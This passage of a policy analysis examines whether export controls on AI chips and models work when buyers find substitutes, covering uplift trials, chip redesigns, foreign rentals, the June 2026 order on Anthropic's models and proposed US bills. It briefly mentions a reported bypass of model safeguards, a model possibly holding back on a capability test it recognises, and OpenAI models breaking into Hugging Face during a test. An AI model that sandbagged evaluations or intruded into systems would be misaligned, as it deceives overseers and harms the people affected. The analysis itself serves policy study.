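The result of a comparison depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool. If each new model raises the chance of success by a fifth compared with the one before, every release looks fairly harmless, but after five releases the chance is about two and a half times what it was. A company that always compares its new model with the best one already available can honestly report a small marginal risk each time, so regulators need a fixed baseline as well as a current one.

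In a controlled uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the AI model, and the other can use only the existing alternatives, usually the internet. This tests substitution directly. If the second group does just as well, the alternatives are good substitutes for the model, at least for those people and that task.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a trial it ran in which people without scientific training wrote plans for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times higher for those using advanced AI models than for those using the internet alone, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, the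 result would imply that about 54 percent of the AI group did.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar advantage on computer-based tasks. Novices with AI models were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts using the internet on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores.

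The advantage was much smaller when people had to do the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices carry out a series of biology tasks in a laboratory. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and one estimate put its advantage on a typical task at 1.4 times (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The trial therefore rules out an enormous effect but is consistent with a modest one in either direction.

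These results are consistent if AI mostly supplies knowledge and the hard part of laboratory work is manual skill. In that case, a control that denied novices a good model would hinder their planning more than their laboratory work. But Hong's team used models from mid-2025, and later ones may be better at guiding practical work. The participants were also novices, so the trial didn't measure how much a model helps a trained biologist.

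None of these trials directly measures the effect of a control on closed models. They compared AI with the internet, but an actor who loses access to a closed model in 2026 can also use an open-weight one. A better trial would give one group the best closed model, a second group the best open-weight model and a third group only the internet. The difference in performance between the first two groups would be the effect of the control.

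GLM-5.2 was nearly level with the best closed models on graduate-level science questions. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. If knowledge is what novices lack, an open-weight model may be a closer substitute in biology than in hacking.

### Screening orders for DNA

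Companies that make DNA to order often use software to flag requests for sequences too similar to known ones from dangerous organisms and toxins. This is in effect a control list, but each entry also covers close relatives, much as the US order on fentanyl covers similar drugs.

AI protein-design tools make this approach less reliable, because two proteins can do the same thing without having very similar sequences. Wittmann and colleagues (2025, in *Science*) tested four screening programs on tens of thousands of AI-designed variants of 72 harmful proteins. The programs recognised the original proteins well but were much less consistent with the variants, and one flagged only about 23 percent of them.

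The researchers told the screening companies privately and worked with them on repairs before publishing. After the repairs, the programs flagged 72 percent of the variants on average, and 97 percent of those that seemed most likely to work like the original. The second figure matters more because a variant that does nothing can't substitute for a toxin.

The screening still relies on similarity, so newer design tools may again produce variants that it misses. The repaired programs missed about 3 percent of the most worrying variants. Wittmann and colleagues worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been harmful.

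## What happened when AI chips and models were restricted

The United States has restricted AI chips since October 2022, so buyers have had four years to look for substitutes. It restricted two named AI models for only 18 days in June 2026, and most of their users had little time to do anything but wait. The evidence on chips is therefore much better than the evidence on models.

### Chips redesigned to fit under each limit

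The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, cut its chips' data rate without reducing their arithmetic speed and sold these versions in China as the A800 and H800. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the data-rate test with one for performance density, which brought both chips under the rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 where the lower tier of entry 3A090 starts for chips with fairly low performance density.

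Nvidia redesigned its chips twice to meet the limit, but the second redesign reduced performance far more. The A800 and H800 calculated about as fast as the chips they replaced. The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of the time, has a performance score of 15,832, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and the H20 scores only 15 percent of that. The H20 was a better substitute for running a finished model than for training one, because running a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20 could read its memory quickly.

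In April 2025 US officials told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below every threshold, and that summer they relented. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). AMD's rival MI325X also qualifies for the easier licence review, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. One condition printed in the Federal Register (2026) limits a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number it ships to customers in the United States.

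The H200 has the same score as the H100, so the best chip a Chinese company could hope to buy legally became nearly seven times as fast on paper.

### What Tencent did with permitted chips

In November 2024 the Chinese company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model that matched or beat other leading open-weight models on several tests. Tencent stated in its notes that it had trained the model on H20s. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) presented this as the first concrete public evidence that a Chinese laboratory could train a leading model on chips the controls allowed.

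They checked the claim against Tencent's published training code. The code could run only on fairly recent Nvidia data-centre chips, but it does not show whether Tencent used H20s or H100s, so the claim that it used H20s rests on Tencent's word. Tencent had an obvious reason to name a lawful chip, but its researchers had openly reported using restricted chips for other models that year, which makes the H20 claim easier to believe.

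Tencent used software to get more out of its chips. Its model activates only some of its parts for each word, which reduces the computation needed. Tencent also used less precise numbers, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast, and spread the model across many chips so that no single chip had to hold all of it.

Gupta and colleagues concluded that controls based on hardware thresholds were futile, which goes further than their evidence. They put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but on the Bureau's measure it is less than a sixth. Hunyuan-Large was also a modest project. It uses 52 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 7 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND formula its training took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 2 percent of 10^26. The case shows that permitted chips were good enough for a model of that size in 2024.

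American developers use the same software techniques on better chips. If a new method doubles what everyone gets from a chip, a developer with six times the computing power keeps that sixfold advantage. But a harmful function that requires a fixed level of ability becomes easier for everyone to achieve, including people limited to permitted chips. Efficiency gains therefore weaken a control meant to stop a particular harm much more than one meant to preserve a lead.

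*Whack-a-Chip* also describes Chinese companies stockpiling chips before new limits took effect. The companies bought the chips lawfully before the government listed them, so this was neither substitution nor evasion. A gap between announcing a control and applying it can therefore help buyers a lot.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they were not allowed to buy. The October 2023 rule restricted chip exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia that sold computing time to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review.

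ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. Their share of the computing power that can train the most advanced models was higher, at a third, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. That third equals about 1.2 million H100s, roughly as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. These are rough figures from a model. In April, before it rebuilt the model, ChinaTalk put the rented share of all Chinese computing power at more than a third.

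Renting a listed chip is a very good substitute for buying one. The customer uses the same chip and mainly loses the assurance that nobody can switch it off. Rented chips are also easy to locate, at least for now. About 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia.

Some of this renting may have been unlawful. In November 2026 the Bureau said that its 2023 rule had always required a licence where a Chinese company was a data centre's main user, meaning that it used more than half of the computing power. The Bureau's older advice had treated computing services as outside export control, and National Law Review points out that the new position will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. If the Bureau's reading of an ambiguous phrase is right, the largest rentals were evasion rather than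 substitution.

Under the first controls, Chinese companies lawfully bought chips through foreign subsidiaries, but since November 2023 the licence requirement has depended on where a company is headquartered. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that the requirement still applied to subsidiaries anywhere in the world (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

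### Smuggling

Some buyers evaded the controls by smuggling chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 a chip, that would be about 5,000 chips, less than half a percent of the number ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent.

One prosecution is a poor guide to the total amount of chip smuggling. US officials have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, though it is still unclear how many of them reached Chinese users. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The laboratories could only have rented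 or smuggled these chips, and the traces in a finished model cannot be used to tell which.

### Chinese-made chips

A Chinese chip as good as Nvidia's would make the American list irrelevant in the long run. Beijing has tried to encourage the development of such a chip by limiting its own companies' choices. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200 after Washington opened the way for its sale. The H200 is better than the domestic alternatives, but each one sold reduces demand for Chinese chips.

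Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China does not put the race for the best AI above everything else. It could equally mean that Beijing expects the restrictions to return and would accept worse chips now to get a supplier Washington can't cut off.

Chinese companies seem to have wanted the better chips anyway. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to export 1.12 million H200s to their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a disclosure by the US House of Representatives in November 2026. The Bureau returned all the applications without action. The chips would have added about as much computing power as China's entire rented supply.

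Some Chinese-designed chips also depend on foreign factories, so they offer little protection against controls on manufacturing. A Chinese company could design an advanced chip and have it made in Taiwan or South Korea if the manufacturer certified that the design needed no licence. The Bureau narrowed this option in November 2026, and the manufacturers TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and others, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. Some of the paused chips were for phones and will probably get approval.

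### Whether computing power still holds Chinese developers back

Developers have applied for more than a million restricted chips and rented on this scale, which they would not do if they had adequate substitutes. This is the best evidence that the chip controls still restrict something they want.

Total computing power shows the same pattern. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15 percent, according to Epoch AI figures that Gomes quotes. ChinaTalk's newer estimate implies that China has the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s suitable for training the most advanced models, or three times what one American developer was using a year earlier. Before the latest rule, Chinese cloud companies were on course to lease nearly 4 gigawatts of data centre capacity abroad by 2029, while the United States expects to have 56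 gigawatts at home by the end of 2026.

The best Chinese models are nonetheless only months behind the best American ones on most tests. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of chip controls failed to open a lasting gap and may have sped up Chinese progress by forcing developers to become efficient. The controls surely did create that pressure, but they could still be working if the gap would have narrowed faster without them. ChinaTalk also gives reasons why a shortage of computing power shows up only partly in the models: a developer in second place can copy ideas that others discovered, distil their models or steal their weights.

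A chip shortage limits a company that wants to serve a model to millions of people or run thousands of copies at once. A country's models can therefore be only a few months behind when a single copy is tested, while the country is much further behind in how much work its AI can do.

### The data-centre rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to regulate rented computing power directly. Exporters now need a licence to send listed chips to any data centre abroad that they know gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate" processing performance. This is the sum of the scores of the listed chips involved. The restricted countries include China, Russia and Iran, and the rule covers any company whose ultimate parent is based in one.

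| Chip | Score per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Not counted, because it is unlisted |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A threshold of 12 million units is low for training. In 16-bit arithmetic, it amounts to 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that, they perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, roughly the number used to train Hunyuan-Large. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations would take more than ten years.

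Entry 3A090 measures each chip separately, as the computer controls of the 1990s measured each machine. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the new rule adds the chips together and combines data centres that share work over a network. A customer therefore can't get round the limit by splitting one training run between two linked data centres. The rule also covers a middleman from an unrestricted country who trains a model for a Chinese company.

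The rule also makes it harder for exporters to plead ignorance. They must be able to show how the data centre checked its customers and who owns them. If the data centre won't or can't answer, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use.

To make diversion harder, the Bureau of Industry and Security now also requires exporters to get a licence to send listed chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is part of an American company and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies.

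Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to know what those customers will do instead. Suppliers began pulling back before the rule appeared. Oracle cancelled a reported plan to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years after American officials raised concerns. Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. That requirement is consistent with the Bureau's reading of its 2023 rule but would leave a large data centre far above the new limit.

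### How much delay the rule might buy

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect as the extra time China needs to reach a given amount of computing power for training advanced models. In its model, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month for every additional 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops.

Suppose the rule's wording covers 95 percent of the rented chips, officials refuse licences for three-quarters of those, and a fifth of what they refuse reaches Chinese companies anyway. The rule then stops 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 57 percent, of the rented chips, and the delay is about six months, the figure in ChinaTalk's title. If officials refused licences for only half of the covered chips, and half of those still reached Chinese companies, the rule would stop 24 percent and the delay would be less than three months. Nobody knows which scenario is closer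 to what will happen, because the Bureau will decide applications case by case and has not published the factors it will consider.

A delay in computing power may not delay a harmful ability by the same amount. A Chinese developer with less rented capacity might train the same model more slowly, train a smaller one that does nearly as well, or cut back on serving customers to keep its research going. The model of computing power does not predict these responses.

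### What the rule still misses

The largest omission is data centres in the United States. The wording covers exports and foreign transfers, so it does not apply to a chip installed in Virginia, and a Chinese company could apparently rent one there without a licence. ChinaTalk expects the Bureau to clarify the point. American investigators could at least reach a data centre in their own country easily.

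"Commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, are also exempt. The definition excludes any system that generates new content, but the same chips can run both kinds of system, so an inspector would have to know what they were running at any given time. The exemption could be very large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest data center sites in Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

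Small rentals remain lawful too. A company could rent 700 H100s in each of several data centres as long as the groups did not work together as one system. This would be of little use for training one large model, because training requires constant communication between chips, but it would work well for running many copies of a trained model. Unlisted chips do not count towards the total, so the rule does not cover even a very large cluster of H20s.

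The rule may also be vulnerable in court. The Bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it once thought it lacked that power. WilmerHale notes that Congress never passed the bill. Enforcement is also uncertain for political reasons. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to apply it, and that department is suspected of stalling earlier action on diverted chips.

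The rule also doesn't restrict the use of American models. A Chinese company that can't rent enough chips to run its own model may still be able to pay to use someone else's.

### The June 2026 order

The US has tried to restrict that kind of access by export control only once, in its order to Anthropic. The order concerned Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which have the same underlying abilities. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to selected organisations and Fable 5, which has more safeguards, to the public.

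On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. A US official confirmed the letter to reporters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

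On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5, the law firm Mayer Brown writes on Mondaq. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

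In exchange for the government lifting the restrictions, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with officials on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the option of restoring the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Unlike an ordinary export control, the order cut off American customers along with foreign ones. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

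### Whether the ability was "widely available"

Officials never published a full explanation. Press reports said that an American company had told them of a way round the models' safeguards, which could give users the ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Another report, from a single source, said that officials also feared a group linked to China had used Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it, according to Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*

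Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. It said it had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. It said this ability was "widely available from other models" and that defenders used it every day. Anthropic was an interested party, since it stood to lose hundreds of millions of users and was preparing a share listing. But a security researcher who had seen the work also doubted that it was really a bypass, and a group of cybersecurity experts wrote to ask the government to reverse the order.

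Anthropic's claim was only about what the demonstration showed, so it could be true even if the models were much more capable than their rivals. Mythos Preview, an earlier version, had been well ahead of the trend at building exploits. The important question was whether someone could extend the bypass to reach those stronger abilities. Anthropic reported that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a general way past Fable 5's safeguards, but it expected that someone eventually would. On that evidence, the risk was real but not obviously urgent.

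The end of the order does not settle the argument, because the government's conditions concerned monitoring and cooperation, and it did not announce that other models could do the same. The government also seems to have noticed the problem of substitutes. While Anthropic's models were restricted, officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and OpenAI did so. But GPT-5.5, the substitute Anthropic had named, stayed on sale.

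Hoefer distinguishes between restricting a model for its marginal risk and restricting it because it has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's objection assumes that marginal risk is the right standard. The best argument for restricting any dangerous ability is that nobody can take it back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This argument is persuasive for model weights but weaker for a service, because the developer can close an account, though it can't recover the answers already given.

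### Whether users moved to Chinese models

The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order. It published the weights under a permissive licence and promised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the release as the market's response to the order. Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised one free of "the risk of export controls".

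Z.ai cannot have built GLM-5.2 in response to the order, because training such a model takes months, but it could have chosen the date or the well-timed slogan in response. The announcement shows what Z.ai hoped customers wanted, but it is little evidence of whether they switched.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of the usage among its top models in 2026. This is good evidence of a large shift among OpenRouter's customers, but most of it must have happened before June. If the share rose steadily over about 18 months, it grew by more than three percentage points a month, so a two-point increase during the order would have been normal. Attributing any switching to the order would require daily figures showing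 a jump above that trend after 12 June, and preferably a partial reversal after 1 July.

The 61 percent also covers only use through OpenRouter, whose customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models. Many are probably looking for low prices. People who use ChatGPT or Claude directly don't appear in its figures. OpenRouter also counts text processed rather than users, so one developer running a cheap model day and night can outweigh thousands of people asking occasional questions.

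For most of Anthropic's customers, the easiest substitute was another American model or an older Anthropic model. The clearest known case of a forced switch to a Chinese model that summer was Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in, but the order had nothing to do with that switch.

The order may have had a slower effect on governments. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser believe the damage to trust will be hard to repair. That is plausible, and if a government takes years to move its systems to an open-weight model, the move would not show up in data from June. But Singapore and the United Arab Emirates already had projects based on Qwen before the order, so it would only partly explain any further shift toward open-weight models.

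### Accusations of large-scale distillation

American developers worry more about distillation than about losing customers, because a rival that has trained on their models' answers keeps the benefit after they close its account. In June 2026, Anthropic told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI suspended users connected to Alibaba over suspected distillation, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). Moonshot came under suspicion in July, after it released Kimi K3.

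The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and they benefit if officials see a rival's progress as copying. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they helped. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, 29 million of them would come to 29 billion tokens, less than half a percent of what Hunyuan-Large trained on. That much well-chosen data can improve a model a great deal at particular tasks, but it can't replace the rest of the training, so a company that distils still needs a great many chips. It would also probably have fallen below the threshold in entry 4E091's test for borrowed data, which is set at a tenth of training operations.

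Some access by Chinese companies was legal. OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in Singapore, according to a Financial Times report that the Atlantic Council discusses. Google said it allows such services under terms that ban distillation. OpenAI said it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely links to the Chinese military, but that list restricts the Pentagon's own purchases and doesn't bar American companies from selling to them.

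A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba needs a licence to buy a single H200, because the chip rules depend on where a buyer's parent company is based. But it can lawfully pay an American company for answers from a model trained on thousands of H200s. Developers set their own policies on whom to serve, and these differ.

The US government has so far treated distillation mainly as theft. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House called it a national security concern, and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation of Chinese intellectual property theft that could lead to sanctions. Sanctions might make the next model harder to build or sell, but they could not withdraw Kimi K3 now that it has been released.

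## Control designs that do not depend on a complete list

A control list needs a new entry whenever buyers find a substitute for an item on it. Three designs described earlier reduce that problem: the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban based on purpose, the ABM Treaty's clause on future technology and the class-wide order on fentanyl analogues. Other designs base controls on what the exporter knows about the buyer, an input that every route to a capability requires, a model's test results or the company that built the model. Most of these still need a list, usually of dangerous uses or abilities.

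### Catch-all controls and Iraq

In the 1980s Iraq bought industrial equipment from Western companies for secret nuclear, chemical and missile programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes using large electromagnets. The United States had used calutrons for its first atomic bomb, then abandoned them for more efficient methods. Suppliers' control lists concentrated on the newer methods, so Iraq could buy much of what a calutron needs as ordinary industrial equipment. But calutrons were a poor substitute, and Iraq's had made less than a kilogram of enriched uranium, well short of weapons grade, when the war stopped them.

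The crisis over Kuwait had already drawn attention to Iraq's suppliers, so the United States announced its main catch-all controls in December 1990, before inspectors had seen any of this. The controls required exporters to get a licence for any item, listed or not, that they knew was for missiles or for chemical or biological weapons. The EU adopted a common catch-all in 1994.

A catch-all gives officials one more chance to refuse a sale, which helps only if they want to refuse it. Iraq is therefore a weaker argument for catch-alls than it first seems. Between 1985 and 1990, the US Commerce Department reviewed and approved 771 licences for sensitive exports to Iraq, worth about $1.5 billion.

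Under the US version, an exporter who knows of a prohibited use must apply for a licence, while under the EU version the exporter must tell the national authority, which decides whether the sale needs one. EU countries may extend this duty to exporters who only have grounds to suspect a prohibited use. Since 2021 the EU has also had a catch-all for unlisted surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression.

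Catch-all controls can cover permitted items when they are used together, which entry 3A090 cannot. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence for many unlisted chips if the exporter knew they were for a supercomputer in China. One test for a supercomputer was whether it could perform 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second within about 1,200 cubic metres. Nvidia's H20 is not on the list, but it is rated at 44 trillion a second, so about 4,500 of them in that space would meet the test.

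The knowledge requirement is the weak point of a catch-all control. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he had been unaware of any diversion of chips to China through Megaspeed. Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness", according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Those chips were listed, so the government didn't need a catch-all to control them. If they had been unlisted, the case would have depended entirely on what the company knew.

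Catch-alls have had some clear successes. German officials refused a German company permission to export 22 tonnes of unlisted aluminium tubes because they suspected that North Korea wanted them for uranium centrifuges. The company shipped the tubes anyway in April 2003, supposedly to China, and Germany had them unloaded in Egypt. But officials already suspected that buyer, and licensing figures can't show how many sales a catch-all misses, because an exporter who suspects nothing doesn't apply for a licence.

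After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its weapons turned out to contain many ordinary Western microchips. Western governments and Japan responded with a shared list of customs codes, eventually 50, to tell companies which everyday goods to watch. Exporters find a broad catch-all rule much easier to follow with examples, so such rules tend to lead to new lists.

### Controlling an input that every route needs

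If officials control a complement such as computing power, they don't have to know which route a buyer will take. Suppose a buyer can reach a harmful function with a closed model, an open-weight model or a distilled copy, and each route takes the same amount of computing power. Restricting one of the models leaves two routes open, but limiting the buyer to 30 percent of the necessary computing power blocks all three.

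The limit weakens as people learn to do more with the same input. If better software halves the computing power needed each year, someone with 30 percent of what is needed today will have enough in about 21 months. A government can tighten the control, but each tightening affects more ordinary buyers.

Some uses already need very little computing. A full-length attempt on AISI's simulated company network cost as little as $1.19. No chip control could keep a few dollars' worth of computing from a criminal, but chip controls could still limit someone who wanted to train a new model or run thousands of attacks at once.

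Cloud companies are well placed to apply this sort of control because they have a continuing relationship with the customer, while a chip exporter may never hear from the buyer again. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs, but it had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later. The data-centre rule of November 2026 uses part of the same idea by totalling the chips that a restricted company can use.

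DNA synthesis is a necessary complement to AI design for many biological harms. An AI-designed toxin has to be made before it can hurt anyone, and controls on DNA suppliers apply whichever model produced the design. AI-designed variants can evade screening software, but checks on who is ordering don't depend on recognising the sequence. A US framework issued in 2024 required federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers, but other buyers could still use suppliers that don't. Benchtop DNA synthesisers weaken the control further because their owners don't have to order each sequence.

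### Triggers based on tested ability

Regulators could test what a model can do instead of using training compute as a proxy for its capabilities. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill along these lines, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

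A test of this kind could catch an efficiently trained or distilled model that stays below 10^26 operations, provided the law requires someone to test models that small. Success on the test is much stronger evidence than failure. A model that builds a working exploit has the ability to do so, but one that fails may have been given the wrong tools or too few attempts, or may have held back because it recognised the test.

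Ruling out a small success rate is also expensive. To be 95 percent confident that a model succeeds in fewer than 1 percent of attempts, testers need about 300 failures in a row. AISI's network test costs $85 a run with an Opus model, so 300 runs would cost about $25,000. An attacker whose model succeeds 1 percent of the time needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of success, which would cost about $5,900.

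A review also depends on the agency having enough staff. The American AI Security Act would generally make release conditional on following the NSA's recommendations, but would let the developer release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the same feature in a proposed framework that would have CAISI do the testing. If an agency could finish 48 reviews a year and developers submitted 60 models and major updates, 12 would be released unreviewed. A developer with a worrying model might submit it in a busy month to improve its chances of avoiding review.

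Someone also has to choose which abilities to test for. Anthropic sent members of Congress a draft bill in 2026 that would let the government block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government therefore could not use this power to block a model for giving outstanding help with chemical weapons.

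The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, has a longer list. It covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, loss of control, and certain crimes a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Neither text covers mass surveillance, although it was one of the four harms the Commerce Department named in January 2025. The Act also counts only harm from a "single incident". If a model helped a thousand criminals steal $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the $1 billion threshold.

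A bill's drafters can fail to cover even the case they have in mind. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

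The July text of the FRONTIER Act excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a library book, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that information was already available. This is a sensible baseline, because otherwise developers could use each new model to justify the next. But another part of the definition covers weapons assistance only if it "is not publicly available", and doesn't say that availability from other foundation models should be ignored. A lawyer could argue that anything a free open-weight model will do is publicly available. If a court agreed, the release of one foreign open-weight model could remove a whole type of assistance from the definition.

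### Duties on the developer

A law can impose duties on a company that apply to whatever it builds. The company can't then escape them by renaming a model or splitting it into versions. Such duties can also apply to models that the company uses internally and never sells, which an export control would not cover.

The FRONTIER Act mixes this approach with a compute threshold. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that it is enough to have started. Duties then grow with the company:

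| Tier | Revenue over the past three years | AI development spending over the past three years | Main duty in the July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Also undergo assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A developer must pass both financial tests to enter a tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would fall into neither tier, however capable its models. Anthropic's proposed framework avoids this by covering developers of very large models if they meet either a revenue test or a spending test.

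The compute definition counts later fine-tuning, which closes one of the gaps described earlier, but it does not count the operations used to run a teacher model for distillation. The official in charge must consider advances in efficiency when reviewing the 10^26 threshold but can only raise it, even though greater efficiency is a reason to lower it, because less compute then produces the same ability.

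Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. All three proposals would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues explain, but their designs differ.

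MONITOR is a licensing scheme that reverses the usual logic of a control list by keeping a new advanced model off the market until its developer gets approval. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards and relies mostly on duties to plan, disclose and submit to checks. Both would use independent verification organisations for testing.

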